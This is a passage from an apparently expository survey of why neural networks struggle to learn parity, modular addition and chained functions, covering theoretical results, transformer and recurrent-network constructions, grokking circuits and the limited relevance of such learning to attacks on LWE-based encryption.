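In *The staircase property* (August 2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on two targets over 30 bits. One target was a staircase of ten terms, which the network learned almost perfectly, in order from the shortest term to the longest. The other was the staircase's last term alone, the parity of ten bits, on which the network made no progress.

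The first term makes the target correlate with x₁, so the gradient immediately increases the weight on that bit. Some units then turn on more often when x₁ is +1. When x₁ is +1, the second term, x₁x₂, equals x₂, so the target correlates with the second bit on the strings where those units are on. Once the network learns the second bit, it can learn the third in the same way.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended this idea to targets whose terms add several bits at a time. A target's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has a leap of 1, and a parity of ten bits has a leap of 10. Adding the parity of the first five of those bits as a second term reduces the leap to 5.

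They conjecture that training takes about n^(L−1) steps for a target with leap L, or about n steps if the leap is 1. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors again, that is 10^18 steps for the ten-bit parity, 10^8 with the five-bit term added, and 100 for the full staircase. They proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. The version for bits is still a conjecture and allows for rare exceptions. In an experiment on 100 bits, they trained a network on a sum of terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each term including all the bits of the one before. The network learned the terms in turn, and the error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them.

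Uneven bits help because they effectively turn a parity into a staircase. If each bit has an average of μ, we can write it as μ plus a deviation u whose average is zero. The parity of two bits is then

x₁x₂ = μ² + μu₁ + μu₂ + u₁u₂

Each middle term depends on a single bit, and these terms disappear only when μ is zero, meaning the bits are fair. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved that if the bits have randomly chosen biases, a two-layer network can, with high probability, learn any function of a fixed number of bits from about n² examples. They conclude that the hard cases are rare.

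This may help explain why networks do well on ordinary data, where inputs are seldom perfectly fair and independent. Bias helps less when many bits matter, because the single-bit terms in a parity of k bits have a coefficient of μ^(k−1). If each bit is 1 in 45% of cases, μ is 0.1 and the coefficient is 0.01 for three relevant bits, but 10^−19 for twenty.

### Starting weights and the parity of the whole string

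Only one subset contains all n bits, so the number of possible subsets cannot explain why networks have trouble with the parity of all n bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that whether a network learns this parity depends on its starting weights. If each weight from the inputs starts at +1 or −1 at random, a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network can learn the parity of all or nearly all of the bits perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. The same kind of network does no better than guessing when its weights start from a normal distribution, as is common, unless the number of steps or units is exponentially large.

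If a unit reads four bits with weights of +1 or −1, its weighted sum can only be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. Flipping any one bit changes the parity and moves the sum by exactly 2. The possible sums therefore alternate between even and odd parity, and the output layer only has to learn this pattern. With normally distributed weights, each bit moves the sum by a different amount, so the sums no longer alternate in this way.

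Changing the starting weights can easily remove the advantage. The proof for the full parity allows random changes of up to about 1/n to the ±1 weights. In experiments, a network with three hidden layers could still learn to some extent on 50-bit strings with changes of 0.1 or 0.2, but the same changes prevented learning on longer strings. Training also failed when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. With those weights, flipping an input bit moves the sum by either 2 or 4, depending on the bit, so the sums no longer alternate.

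A month later, in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (January 2025), Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar negative result for every fixed parity with enough relevant bits. They considered networks with one hidden ReLU layer and normally distributed starting weights, trained with random noise added at each step. The number of steps needed for any meaningful progress grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, because a randomly weighted unit's on/off state has almost no correlation with a long parity. For 100 relevant bits, the typical correlation is below about 0.00001, but it can be as large as roughly 0.1 if all the weights are equal.

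These guarantees require far more bits than it takes for training to fail in practice. For 100 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, Shoshani and Shamir's theorem requires about 2,000 relevant bits, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training fail at around 30 input bits. Both negative proofs also assume a loss that falls linearly, without limit, as the output agrees more strongly with the right answer. Abbe and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty with the more common hinge loss, but did not prove it.

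The hard case for ordinary training is therefore a target with many relevant parts and no partial reward for finding some of them, such as the parity of 20 fair bits out of 100. If the target also included the parities of the first 5, 10 and 15 of those bits, the leap would fall from 20 to 5, and the conjectured number of steps would fall from about 10^38 to 10^8.

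## What transformers and recurrent networks can compute, and what they prefer

Whether a network learns the parity of a whole string also depends on its architecture. A transformer processes all positions at once through a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network processes the string one symbol at a time. Both can represent parity under suitable assumptions, but in experiments recurrent networks learn it much more reliably and generalize to strings longer than those they were trained on.

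### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Theorists use Boolean circuits to study the limits of parallel computation. A circuit consists of layers of gates that each compute a simple function of bits, and each input length has its own circuit. AC0 is the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when the number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n². Each AND or OR gate may read any number of inputs.

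With only two layers of AND and OR gates, parity needs an exponential number of gates. Suppose an OR gate combines several AND gates and should output 1 for odd strings, those with an odd number of 1s. If an AND gate does not read one of the bits, flipping that bit does not affect it, so if it turns on for an odd string, it also turns on for an even one. Every AND gate must therefore read all the bits, so it turns on for just one string. There are 2^(n−1) odd strings of n bits, so 30 bits require 536,870,912 AND gates.

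Extra layers reduce the number of gates needed to compute the parity of n bits, but with any fixed number of layers it still grows faster than any polynomial in n. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved this in 1984, which put parity outside AC0. Johan Håstad then showed that with k layers the number of gates grows exponentially with roughly n^(1/(k−1)). Both proofs fix the values of a random selection of the input bits. A single 0 determines the output of an AND gate and a single 1 determines that of an OR gate, so many gates become constant and the circuit can be simplified until it loses a layer. The function that remains is still the parity of the free bits, or its opposite, and after enough rounds the circuit is too simple to compute it.

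The limit depends on keeping the number of layers fixed. A circuit that applies XOR to pairs of bits, then repeatedly to pairs of results, finds the parity of 1,024 bits in ten rounds. Adding threshold gates, as TC0 does, also removes the limit. These gates turn on when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The counting network of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams computes parity with two layers of them, so parity is in TC0.

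### Numerical precision

One forward pass of a transformer resembles a fixed-depth circuit, and the precision of its arithmetic determines its circuit class. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a forward pass stays within TC0 if the number of bits per number grows like the logarithm of the input length, which would be about 20 bits for a million tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* places the forward pass in AC0 if the number of bits is constant, so no such transformer can compute parity at every length.

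The difference comes from counting, because storing a count up to n takes about log₂ n bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a practical example. The 16-bit number format BF16 has no value between 256 and 258, so the language model Llama 2 cannot use it to average exactly 257 positions with equal weight.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* analyses a simplified network that cannot count for a similar reason. Its weights and thresholds come from a fixed grid that does not grow with the number of inputs. If each nonzero weight is at least 1/D and no threshold exceeds W/D, then any W active inputs with nonzero weight are enough to turn a unit on. An OR of ANDs that each read at most W inputs can therefore replace the unit. With 100 inputs and W = 3, this takes at most 166,750 ANDs. A majority gate on 100 inputs needs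 more than 50 active ones, so the same replacement would be enormous. The theorem does not cover ordinary layers with signed weights or normalisation.

These classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit of either kind can compute parity, so membership in AC0 cannot explain an error on five bits. Membership in TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so showing that they can compute parity required finding weights that do it.

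### Building parity from attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave an early result suggesting that transformers might be unable to compute parity. The paper first considers hard attention, where each attention head takes information only from the position with the highest score. Setting a small fraction of the bits to well-chosen values can make the heads attend to those positions. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the other bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output.

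Practical transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn proved that if the network's other operations are smooth enough, changing one of n input symbols changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Flipping one bit changes a string's parity, so the model must give almost the same output for both parities when the string is long, and its confidence in either answer approaches 50%. Its accuracy can still be perfect, because a probability of 0.5001 for "odd" counts as correct when the string is odd.

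Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that uses this loophole. The first layer averages the bits, which gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s. Each position i then compares its own number with k, using three ReLU units:

max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)

This expression is 1 if i = k and 0 for every other whole number, so it marks position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even. For 11000, the mark is at position 2, so the parity is even.

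The model was right on all the random strings tested, which were up to 1,000 bits long. But at 1,000 tokens, the formula for its output probability gives a value within about 0.0000005 of one half. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread, can magnify this difference to reach any desired confidence. In practice, programs add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, so confidence still falls as strings get longer.

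Chiang and Cholak also trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads as their own solution, but it failed to learn parity under every setting they tried. To see why that solution would be hard to find, they varied the weight that computes k/n. Its correct value is 1, and the error oscillates rapidly as the weight moves away from 1. For a string with 500 ones, raising the weight by 0.2% moves the mark from position 500 to 501, which reverses the answer.

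### Why one layer is too few

Chiang and Cholak's construction labels position i in a string of length n with i/n, so the labels change whenever the string gets longer. Later designs avoided this but made other unrealistic assumptions. One with two layers requires hard attention and layer normalisation without the small constant usually added to the denominator. Another, with three layers, requires every position to attend to the whole string, whereas in most language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

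Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed all these assumptions but used four layers. Their model uses soft attention and no layer normalisation, and it works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. It also finds the position whose number equals the count of 1s, then checks whether that number is even. To focus soft attention on a single position, it uses position labels that include the tenth power of the position number, which is 10^30 at position 1,000. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training seems unlikely to find anything similar.

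They also proved that one layer cannot compute parity at all lengths. The proof relies on parity's average sensitivity, which is n for n-bit strings because flipping any bit changes the output. For majority vote on an odd number of bits, flipping a bit changes the output only when the other bits are tied. This happens with probability about √(2/(πn)), so the average sensitivity is n times that, or about √(2n/π). For strings of around 100 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 100 for parity.

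In a one-layer transformer, the output of each attention head at the last position is a ratio of two sums. Once the last bit is fixed, each of the other bits contributes a separate term to these sums, so no two bits are multiplied together. The rest of the layer performs the same number of operations at every string length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the answer therefore depends only on the signs of polynomials whose number and degrees stay fixed as strings get longer.

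Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. A flipped bit can change the transformer's answer only if it changes at least one of the signs, so the answer's average sensitivity has the same kind of limit. Parity's average sensitivity is n, which exceeds this limit when n is large enough. The argument holds even with unlimited numerical precision. The limit is nearly the best possible, because one layer can compute majority.

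### Narrow solutions

With more layers, transformers can represent parity, but training may still fail to find a solution that works on long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this difficulty to the geometry of the weights. They measure how sharp a solution is by moving all the weights a small distance in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output over strings and directions. For a transformer whose outputs are exactly +1 or −1, they proved that on long strings

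sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

The small term shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. The theorem requires the width to be more than 12 times the number of layers, which real models usually satisfy easily. For parity, the first term on the right is always 1, as large as the squared error of an uninformative model that outputs 0 for every string. For majority, the term is about 0.08 at 100 bits and approaches zero as strings get longer, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

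Any given change to the weights, however small, therefore typically ruins a parity solution once the input is long enough. This is because one bit out of n normally has an influence of only about 1/n, as Hahn showed. For a flip of any single bit to change the answer, the network needs either large weights or a layer normalisation step that magnifies small differences by dividing by a very small spread. Hahn and Rofin proved that, if the weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification must grow roughly like √n for parity. A slight change to the weights can greatly alter such a small spread, and so the magnification.

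This also helps explain poor length generalisation. Even if training on short strings brings the weights very close to a solution that works at every length, the remaining error may have no visible effect at the training lengths but still cause failure on longer strings. By the theorem, accuracy will typically break down at some length unless the weights match the solution exactly.

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions by training transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. They trained each model on strings of a single length between 4 and 30, using 10 random starting points for each function and length. Sharpness increased steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased for the other three functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose abruptly just as the error fell to zero.

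Transformers can therefore learn the parity of all the bits at a fixed, moderate length. The experiment doesn't show how often they fail, because the comparison excluded runs that did not reach a low error.

Another experiment used random functions of 10 bits, whose average sensitivity is typically around 5. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and recorded their outputs on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with less training data. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on the complete tables of both the learned and the true functions, and the solutions for the learned functions were also less sharp. Transformers trained on incomplete data thus tend to learn rules in which fewer bits matter.

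This preference is often useful, since many ordinary tasks do not depend on every detail of the input. But it favors the wrong functions for parity, which depends on every bit. Writing out the running parity avoids this problem because each step then depends on only two bits. With this method, sharpness stayed low in the experiments even at lengths of around 300.

The theorem describes the limit of very long strings and gives no specific length at which a solution should fail. It covers transformers in which every position attends to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply when each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The theorem also describes solutions rather than the path that training takes, so although a narrow solution is plausibly hard for gradient descent to reach, proving this would require a separate argument.

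### Recurrent networks on longer strings

A recurrent network keeps an internal state and updates it after each symbol. For parity, it needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and the same update works at every position. Flipping a single bit switches the final state, and the network doesn't need to magnify the change by a large factor to do this.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared transformers and recurrent networks in a study of 20,910 models on 15 tasks. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, both scored 100%. The best transformer scored 52%, barely above chance, even though they tried 10 random starting points and five ways of labelling positions.

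They also found that the internal states of a recurrent network trained on parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the latest bit. Two would have been enough, but the network had clearly learned a procedure that does not depend on the input's length.

Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail on longer strings because the position labels take values that never occurred in training. This may well contribute to failures on tasks such as reversing a string, where order matters. It is a less convincing explanation for parity, where the order of the bits is irrelevant, because one of their five transformer variants used no position labels and, like the others, scored no higher than 52%. The narrow solutions that Hahn and Rofin describe fit this result better.

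Recurrent networks do not generalise better than transformers on every task. The simple recurrent network scored 62% on reversing strings, about the same as the transformer. On sorting, it scored 28% while the transformer scored 92%. The recurrent network does better on parity because its memory suits that task.

### A missing minus sign

Standard recurrent networks are slow to train on long texts because each step has to wait for the one before. Linear recurrent models, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, avoid this by using a simpler update that a computer can calculate for many positions in parallel. In its simplest form, the state h is a single number:

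h_t = a(x_t) · h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

Here x_t is the current symbol, and a and b are learned functions. Mamba's original design keeps the multiplier a between 0 and 1, which prevents it from learning a solution to parity that works at every length.

On a string of 1s, for example, the parity alternates between odd and even at every step, but the state receives the same update each time. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 toward 2, until the steps become too small for the computer to register. If a is 1, the state keeps growing until it exceeds the available precision. The state can't alternate forever in either case.

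A linear recurrent network with the update h ← a(x)h + b(x) can compute parity if a(x) can be negative. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) set a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1, so that each 1 replaces h with 1 − h, and a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0, so that each 0 leaves h unchanged. Starting from h = 0, the string 11000 produces the states 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which are the running parities.

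In larger models, the state is a list of numbers and the multiplier is a matrix, whose eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or flips certain directions. Grazzi and colleagues proved that with finite precision and a fixed number of layers, a linear recurrent model can compute parity at every length only if some matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Their proof extends an earlier one by Sarrof and colleagues, which covered models such as Mamba that update each number in the state separately. The extension covers models such as DeltaNet, which mix the numbers together.

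They modified Mamba by replacing each multiplier s with 2s − 1, which changes its range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation. For DeltaNet, they doubled one term to get the same range. They trained each model on lengths of 3 to 40 and tested it on lengths of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
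|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Hahn and Rofin speculate that any parallel, trainable design with bounded depth will struggle with sensitive functions. The modified Mamba trains in parallel and learns parity, but its depth is not bounded in the same sense. Two successive linear updates combine into one update of the same form, so a computer can process 256 bits in eight rounds of pairing. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, as in the XOR circuit.

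The change also seems to do little harm to ordinary language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained versions of DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, and training remained stable. The modified models were slightly worse at predicting held-out text from the same source, but the modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematics. Average scores on standard benchmarks fell from 46.1 to 45.8 for a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet and rose from 47.3 to 48.2 for a 370-million-parameter Mamba.

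Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative eigenvalues. When a single layer with real eigenvalues reads a long run of 1s, its state eventually settles or alternates between two values, while the correct answer cycles through three. Grazzi and colleagues proved that this kind of counting needs complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations, unless the modulus is a power of two. Mamba's matrices cannot produce rotations even when modified to allow negative eigenvalues. Each of the modified DeltaNet's matrices can produce a reflection, and two reflections in a row make a rotation, which may explain why it scored much higher on modular arithmetic.

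## Adding numbers modulo q

Modular addition means adding N whole numbers between 0 and q − 1 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by q, the modulus. With q = 10 the answer is the last digit of the ordinary sum, and with q = 2 it is the sum's parity. Small networks can learn to add two numbers this way perfectly, but longer sums are much harder. Some modern encryption relies on a version of the problem with secret coefficients, so cryptographers want to know how well networks can learn modular addition.

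### Wrapping round the modulus

Suppose q = 10 and the terms are 8, 7, 9, 6 and 4. The running remainders are 8, 5, 4, 0 and 4. The ordinary sum is 34, so the count reaches 10 and starts again three times, and each restart is called a wrap.

An ordinary sum is easy to learn because raising any term by 1 raises the answer by 1. One unit with a weight of 1 on every input computes it, and nearly correct weights give nearly correct answers, so gradient descent can approach the solution in small steps. Addition modulo q lacks this advantage because the answer returns to 0 each time the sum reaches a multiple of q. With q = 257, sixteen random terms add up to 2,048 on average before reduction. An estimate that is 5% too high misses that sum by about 100, which is a large error when the answer can only be between 0 and 256.

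If you don't know one of the sixteen terms, you can still estimate their ordinary sum to within 128. But all 257 remainders modulo 257 are equally likely, just as one unknown bit leaves both parities equally likely.

In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to these wraps. They calculate that N random terms add up to about N/2 times q on average, so a sum of 128 terms wraps about 64 times. A network can represent the answer by adding the terms and applying a sawtooth function built from ReLU units, so the difficulty is in training, as it is with parity.

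### Periodic targets

In a hidden version of the task, each term has a secret coefficient that the learner must infer from examples. The answer is a periodic function of the weighted sum, repeating each time the sum grows by q. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved that for periodic targets the gradient is almost the same whatever the coefficients are, which is also why hidden parities are hard to learn.

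For example, let the target be the cosine of 2π times the weighted sum, with normally distributed inputs, and suppose the learner knows everything except the coefficients. Treat each list of coefficients as a point in space. Two waves whose coefficients are a distance of 1 apart have an average product of only about one billionth, so they are almost orthogonal, like two different parities. If δ is the distance from the learner's guess to the nearest solution, the mean squared error is very close to

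1 − e^(−2π²δ²)

unless the guess is near zero. The error is 0.18 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.99 at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 1 it is within three billionths of its level far away. Shamir points out that this surface has no bad local minima, but training that starts on the plateau has practically no slope to follow.

The theorem holds for any network trained with approximate gradients. It requires a moderately large number of inputs with a smooth distribution, and coefficients that point in a random direction and are large enough for the target to repeat several times over typical inputs. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the hardness result to all polynomial-time algorithms, under cryptographic assumptions.

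In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) directly studied whole numbers, which do not have a smooth distribution. Each training example pairs a number x with the remainder of ax modulo a large prime p, where a is secret and random. They proved that the variance of the gradient across possible values of a shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors, and their measurements suggest that it shrinks like 1/p. Networks trained to predict whether the remainder was odd or even were less likely to succeed as p grew.

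However, they prove only that a whole training run needs more than about p^(1/6) steps, which is roughly 100 for a 40-bit prime if we ignore constants and logarithms. The limits are much stronger with several terms. Takhanov and colleagues cite a proof by Yang that a statistical-query learner needs time on the order of p^((n−1)/2) to predict a yes-or-no property of the remainder much better than chance, where n is the number of terms. For 16 terms and p = 257, that is about 10^18.

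These results do not cover the plain sum, where every coefficient is 1 and the learner has no secret to find. The evidence that long plain sums are hard to learn comes from experiments.

### Two terms on a circle

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations modulo 97. Each table has more than 9,000 entries, and the network received every number as a separate symbol, with no indication of its size. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table answered its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the other half until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to learn it. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. It did not happen for x³ + xy² + y, where the network only memorised its examples, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

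Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. It places the numbers evenly round a circle, with a at the angle 360° × a/113, and adds their angles. Sums of 113 or more wrap round automatically, because a full turn leads back to the same point. For example, 100 and 50 become 318.6° and 159.3°, which add up to 477.9°. This is the same direction as 117.9°, the angle for 37, which is correct because 150 − 113 = 37.

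The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It combines the angles A and B using two standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then gives each possible answer, with angle C, the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 when C points in the same direction as A + B, and lower otherwise. On a single circle, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, so the margin is very small. The network repeats the calculation on five circles and adds up the scores. On these circles, adding 1 moves a number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round instead of one. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

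Sums of such scores account for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the error rose significantly when they removed the components for any one of the five circles, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the components for all five.

The circuit formed gradually, much as the weights for sparse parities improve while accuracy is still flat. The network first memorised its training examples, which were 30% of all pairs. The circuit then grew between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, with no visible improvement on new pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

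Other training settings can produce different circuits, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an algorithm common to them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer learns multiplication modulo a prime by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which equals 1. This is consistent with the fact that learning to multiply by a secret number is hard, because here the network sees both factors and trains on a large share of a small multiplication table.

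The trigonometry becomes unwieldy with more terms. The cosine of a sum of two angles expands into two products, while the cosine of a sum of 16 angles expands into 32,768 products of 16 factors each. When q = 2, the only angles are 0° and 180°, so every sine is zero and the only remaining product, the product of the cosines, is the parity.

Training on a large share of the possible sums also becomes impossible. With 16 terms and q = 257, there are about 4 × 10^38 of them.

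### From six terms to 128

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, list the best earlier results. The longest sums had six terms, with moduli of 11 and 23. The largest modulus was 1,000, for sums of two terms, with 73% accuracy. Saxena and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to add 16 to 128 terms, with moduli from 257 to 974,269. Training each model took around three hours on one graphics processor. Following earlier work, they gave the network each number as a point on a circle and had it answer with a point, so it did not need to learn this representation itself.

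Their main change was to add training examples with many zeros. With 16 terms, about 16% of the examples had at most four nonzero terms. If only one term is nonzero, it equals the answer, so these examples link individual terms to the answer, as uneven bits do for parity. The test still used ordinary random inputs. For 16 terms and q = 257, the proportion of answers correct to within 0.5% of q rose from 1.3% to 99.8%. For 128 terms, it was between 92.9% and 96.1%, depending on the modulus.

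The network learned sums with few nonzero terms first. A fixed mixture of easy and hard examples worked more reliably than a curriculum that started with easy ones. For 128 terms and q = 257, the mixture averaged 95.8% on the same measure, compared with 85.1% for the curriculum. Mixing short and long strings also raised exact accuracy on 256-bit parity from 50.2% to 99.4%.

They also added a penalty for answers near the centre of the circle. A network that cannot predict the answer minimises its squared error by choosing the centre, which is the average of all the points, and training can get stuck there. The penalty is proportional to r² + 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre, so it is smallest on the circle itself. For 16 and 32 terms, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the data.

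Zeros reduce the number of wraps, but this is probably not the whole explanation. When Saxena and colleagues filled the empty places with 160 instead of 0, results for q = 257 were almost the same, even though the 160s add wraps. Both mixtures contain many examples in which only a few terms vary freely.

Kikuchi and colleagues reduced the number of wraps without changing the inputs. For a random fraction of the training examples, the network has to give the remainder for a larger modulus, Kq. With q = 10 and K = 4, the correct answer to the earlier example is 34 instead of 4. For 16 terms and q = 257, they used K = 6 in 30% of training examples, which gives an auxiliary modulus of 1,542. About 95% of random sums lie between one and two times this number, so their auxiliary answer is the ordinary sum minus 1,542, which is easy to learn.

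### Near misses and exact answers

Most of these scores count near misses as correct, although only the exact remainder is right. With q = 974,269, a tolerance of 0.5% of q accepts 9,743 different values. A network that picked one of them at random would score 100% but give the exact remainder only about once in 9,743 attempts.

Kikuchi and colleagues tested both kinds of accuracy. The table shows their results for q = 257 after training on a million examples.

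| Terms | Exact, auxiliary modulus | Exact, added zeros | Within 5% of q, auxiliary modulus | Within 5% of q, added zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.4% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| 32 | 88.5% | 44.9% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| 64 | 81.1% | 23.4% | 98.1% | 53.3% |

They tested exact accuracy only up to q = 433, where the auxiliary modulus reached 53.8% for 64 terms. For q = 974,269, they report only how often the answer is off by at most 5% of q, which guessing would achieve about 10% of the time. The abstract gives 97.0% for 64 terms and 100,000 training examples, compared with 9.5% for the method with added zeros. But the detailed results list these figures under 128 terms and a million examples, and give 97.8% and 55.8% for 64 terms.

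The ranking of the two methods also depends on the network's settings. In a test with eight terms and q = 97, removing the constants that units add to their weighted sums cut the exact accuracy of the earlier added-zeros method from 74.9% to 1.2%, while the auxiliary-modulus method stayed above 90%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the added-zeros method to 98.5%, the best result in the comparison, and lowered the auxiliary-modulus method to 14.2%. The main experiments used no dropout, so they may understate how well the added-zeros method can do.

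### Learning with errors

In learning with errors (LWE), the task is to find secret coefficients from many examples, each giving a list of numbers and their weighted sum modulo q with a small random error added. Suppose q = 17 and the secret coefficients are 1, 0, 1 and 1. For the numbers 5, 12, 9 and 14, the weighted sum is 28 and the remainder modulo 17 is 11. An error of +1 changes the answer to 12. As with noisy parities, the errors make Gaussian elimination fail.

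*GPU Acceleration of Learning With Errors KEMs Using OpenACC for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains that proofs connect the difficulty of LWE to that of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards institute NIST has adopted ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Its security relies on the difficulty of a structured version of LWE with q = 3,329.

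An attacker can train a network to predict the answers, and even low accuracy may be enough to recover the secret, so near misses can be useful. Saxena and colleagues tried a simplified attack with no errors and with secrets made of 0s and 1s. With 64 terms, their networks recovered secrets containing six 1s in 15% to 20% of runs with the penalty and in none without it. Earlier attacks had managed only about three 1s.

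This is still far from a practical attack. A computer could check all of the about 75 million ways to place six 1s among 64 positions, and elimination would solve the error-free problem immediately. By contrast, ML-KEM-768, the middle of the standard's three versions, has 768 secret coefficients, and about 480 of them are nonzero under the distribution that *Module Lattice Security (Part II)* (2026) describes.

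The more serious threats to LWE come from other methods. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) says the best-known attacks use lattice reduction, which looks for short vectors in a lattice. *Module Lattice Security (Part II)* improves a different, algebraic attack, but finds that an exponential barrier still protects ML-KEM against it. *Module Lattice Security (Part III)* (2026) argues that security against one such algebraic attack now depends on the resources a quantum computation would require.

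The title of *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* (2026) claims a polynomial-time quantum attack on Module-LWE, the version of LWE behind ML-KEM. If the claim is right, a sufficiently large quantum computer could break ML-KEM, but the attack would not depend on neural networks learning modular addition. NIST says the underlying lattice problems are presumed to be hard, and it has selected non-lattice methods to evaluate as a possible backup.

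## Functions made by chaining other functions

A program can find a parity or a modular sum by repeating one small step and passing each result on to the next. In k-fold composition, k functions apply in turn, each to the output of the one before, and every step can use a different function. The functions may be nothing more than lookup tables:

| Person → mother | Woman → employer | Employer → city |
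|---|---|---|
| Ana → Ruth | Clara → Star Mills | Hill School → Oslo |
| Ben → Clara | Mina → Harbour Bank | Star Mills → Turin |
| Dev → Mina | Ruth → Hill School | Harbour Bank → Quito |

To find the city where Ana's mother works, you look up Ana's mother, Ruth, in the first table, Ruth's employer, Hill School, in the second, and Hill School's city, Oslo, in the third. This is a three-fold composition. Researchers who study language models call each lookup a hop, and an intermediate result such as Ruth a bridge. Without the middle table, you cannot tell from the other two which of the three cities is more likely, just as you cannot tell the parity of a string of bits when one bit is hidden.

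Parity is a chain of this kind, in which each bit either keeps or switches the running answer. The order of the switches doesn't matter, so counting them is enough to find the answer, a shortcut that most chains of lookup tables don't have.

### Small parts and visible traces

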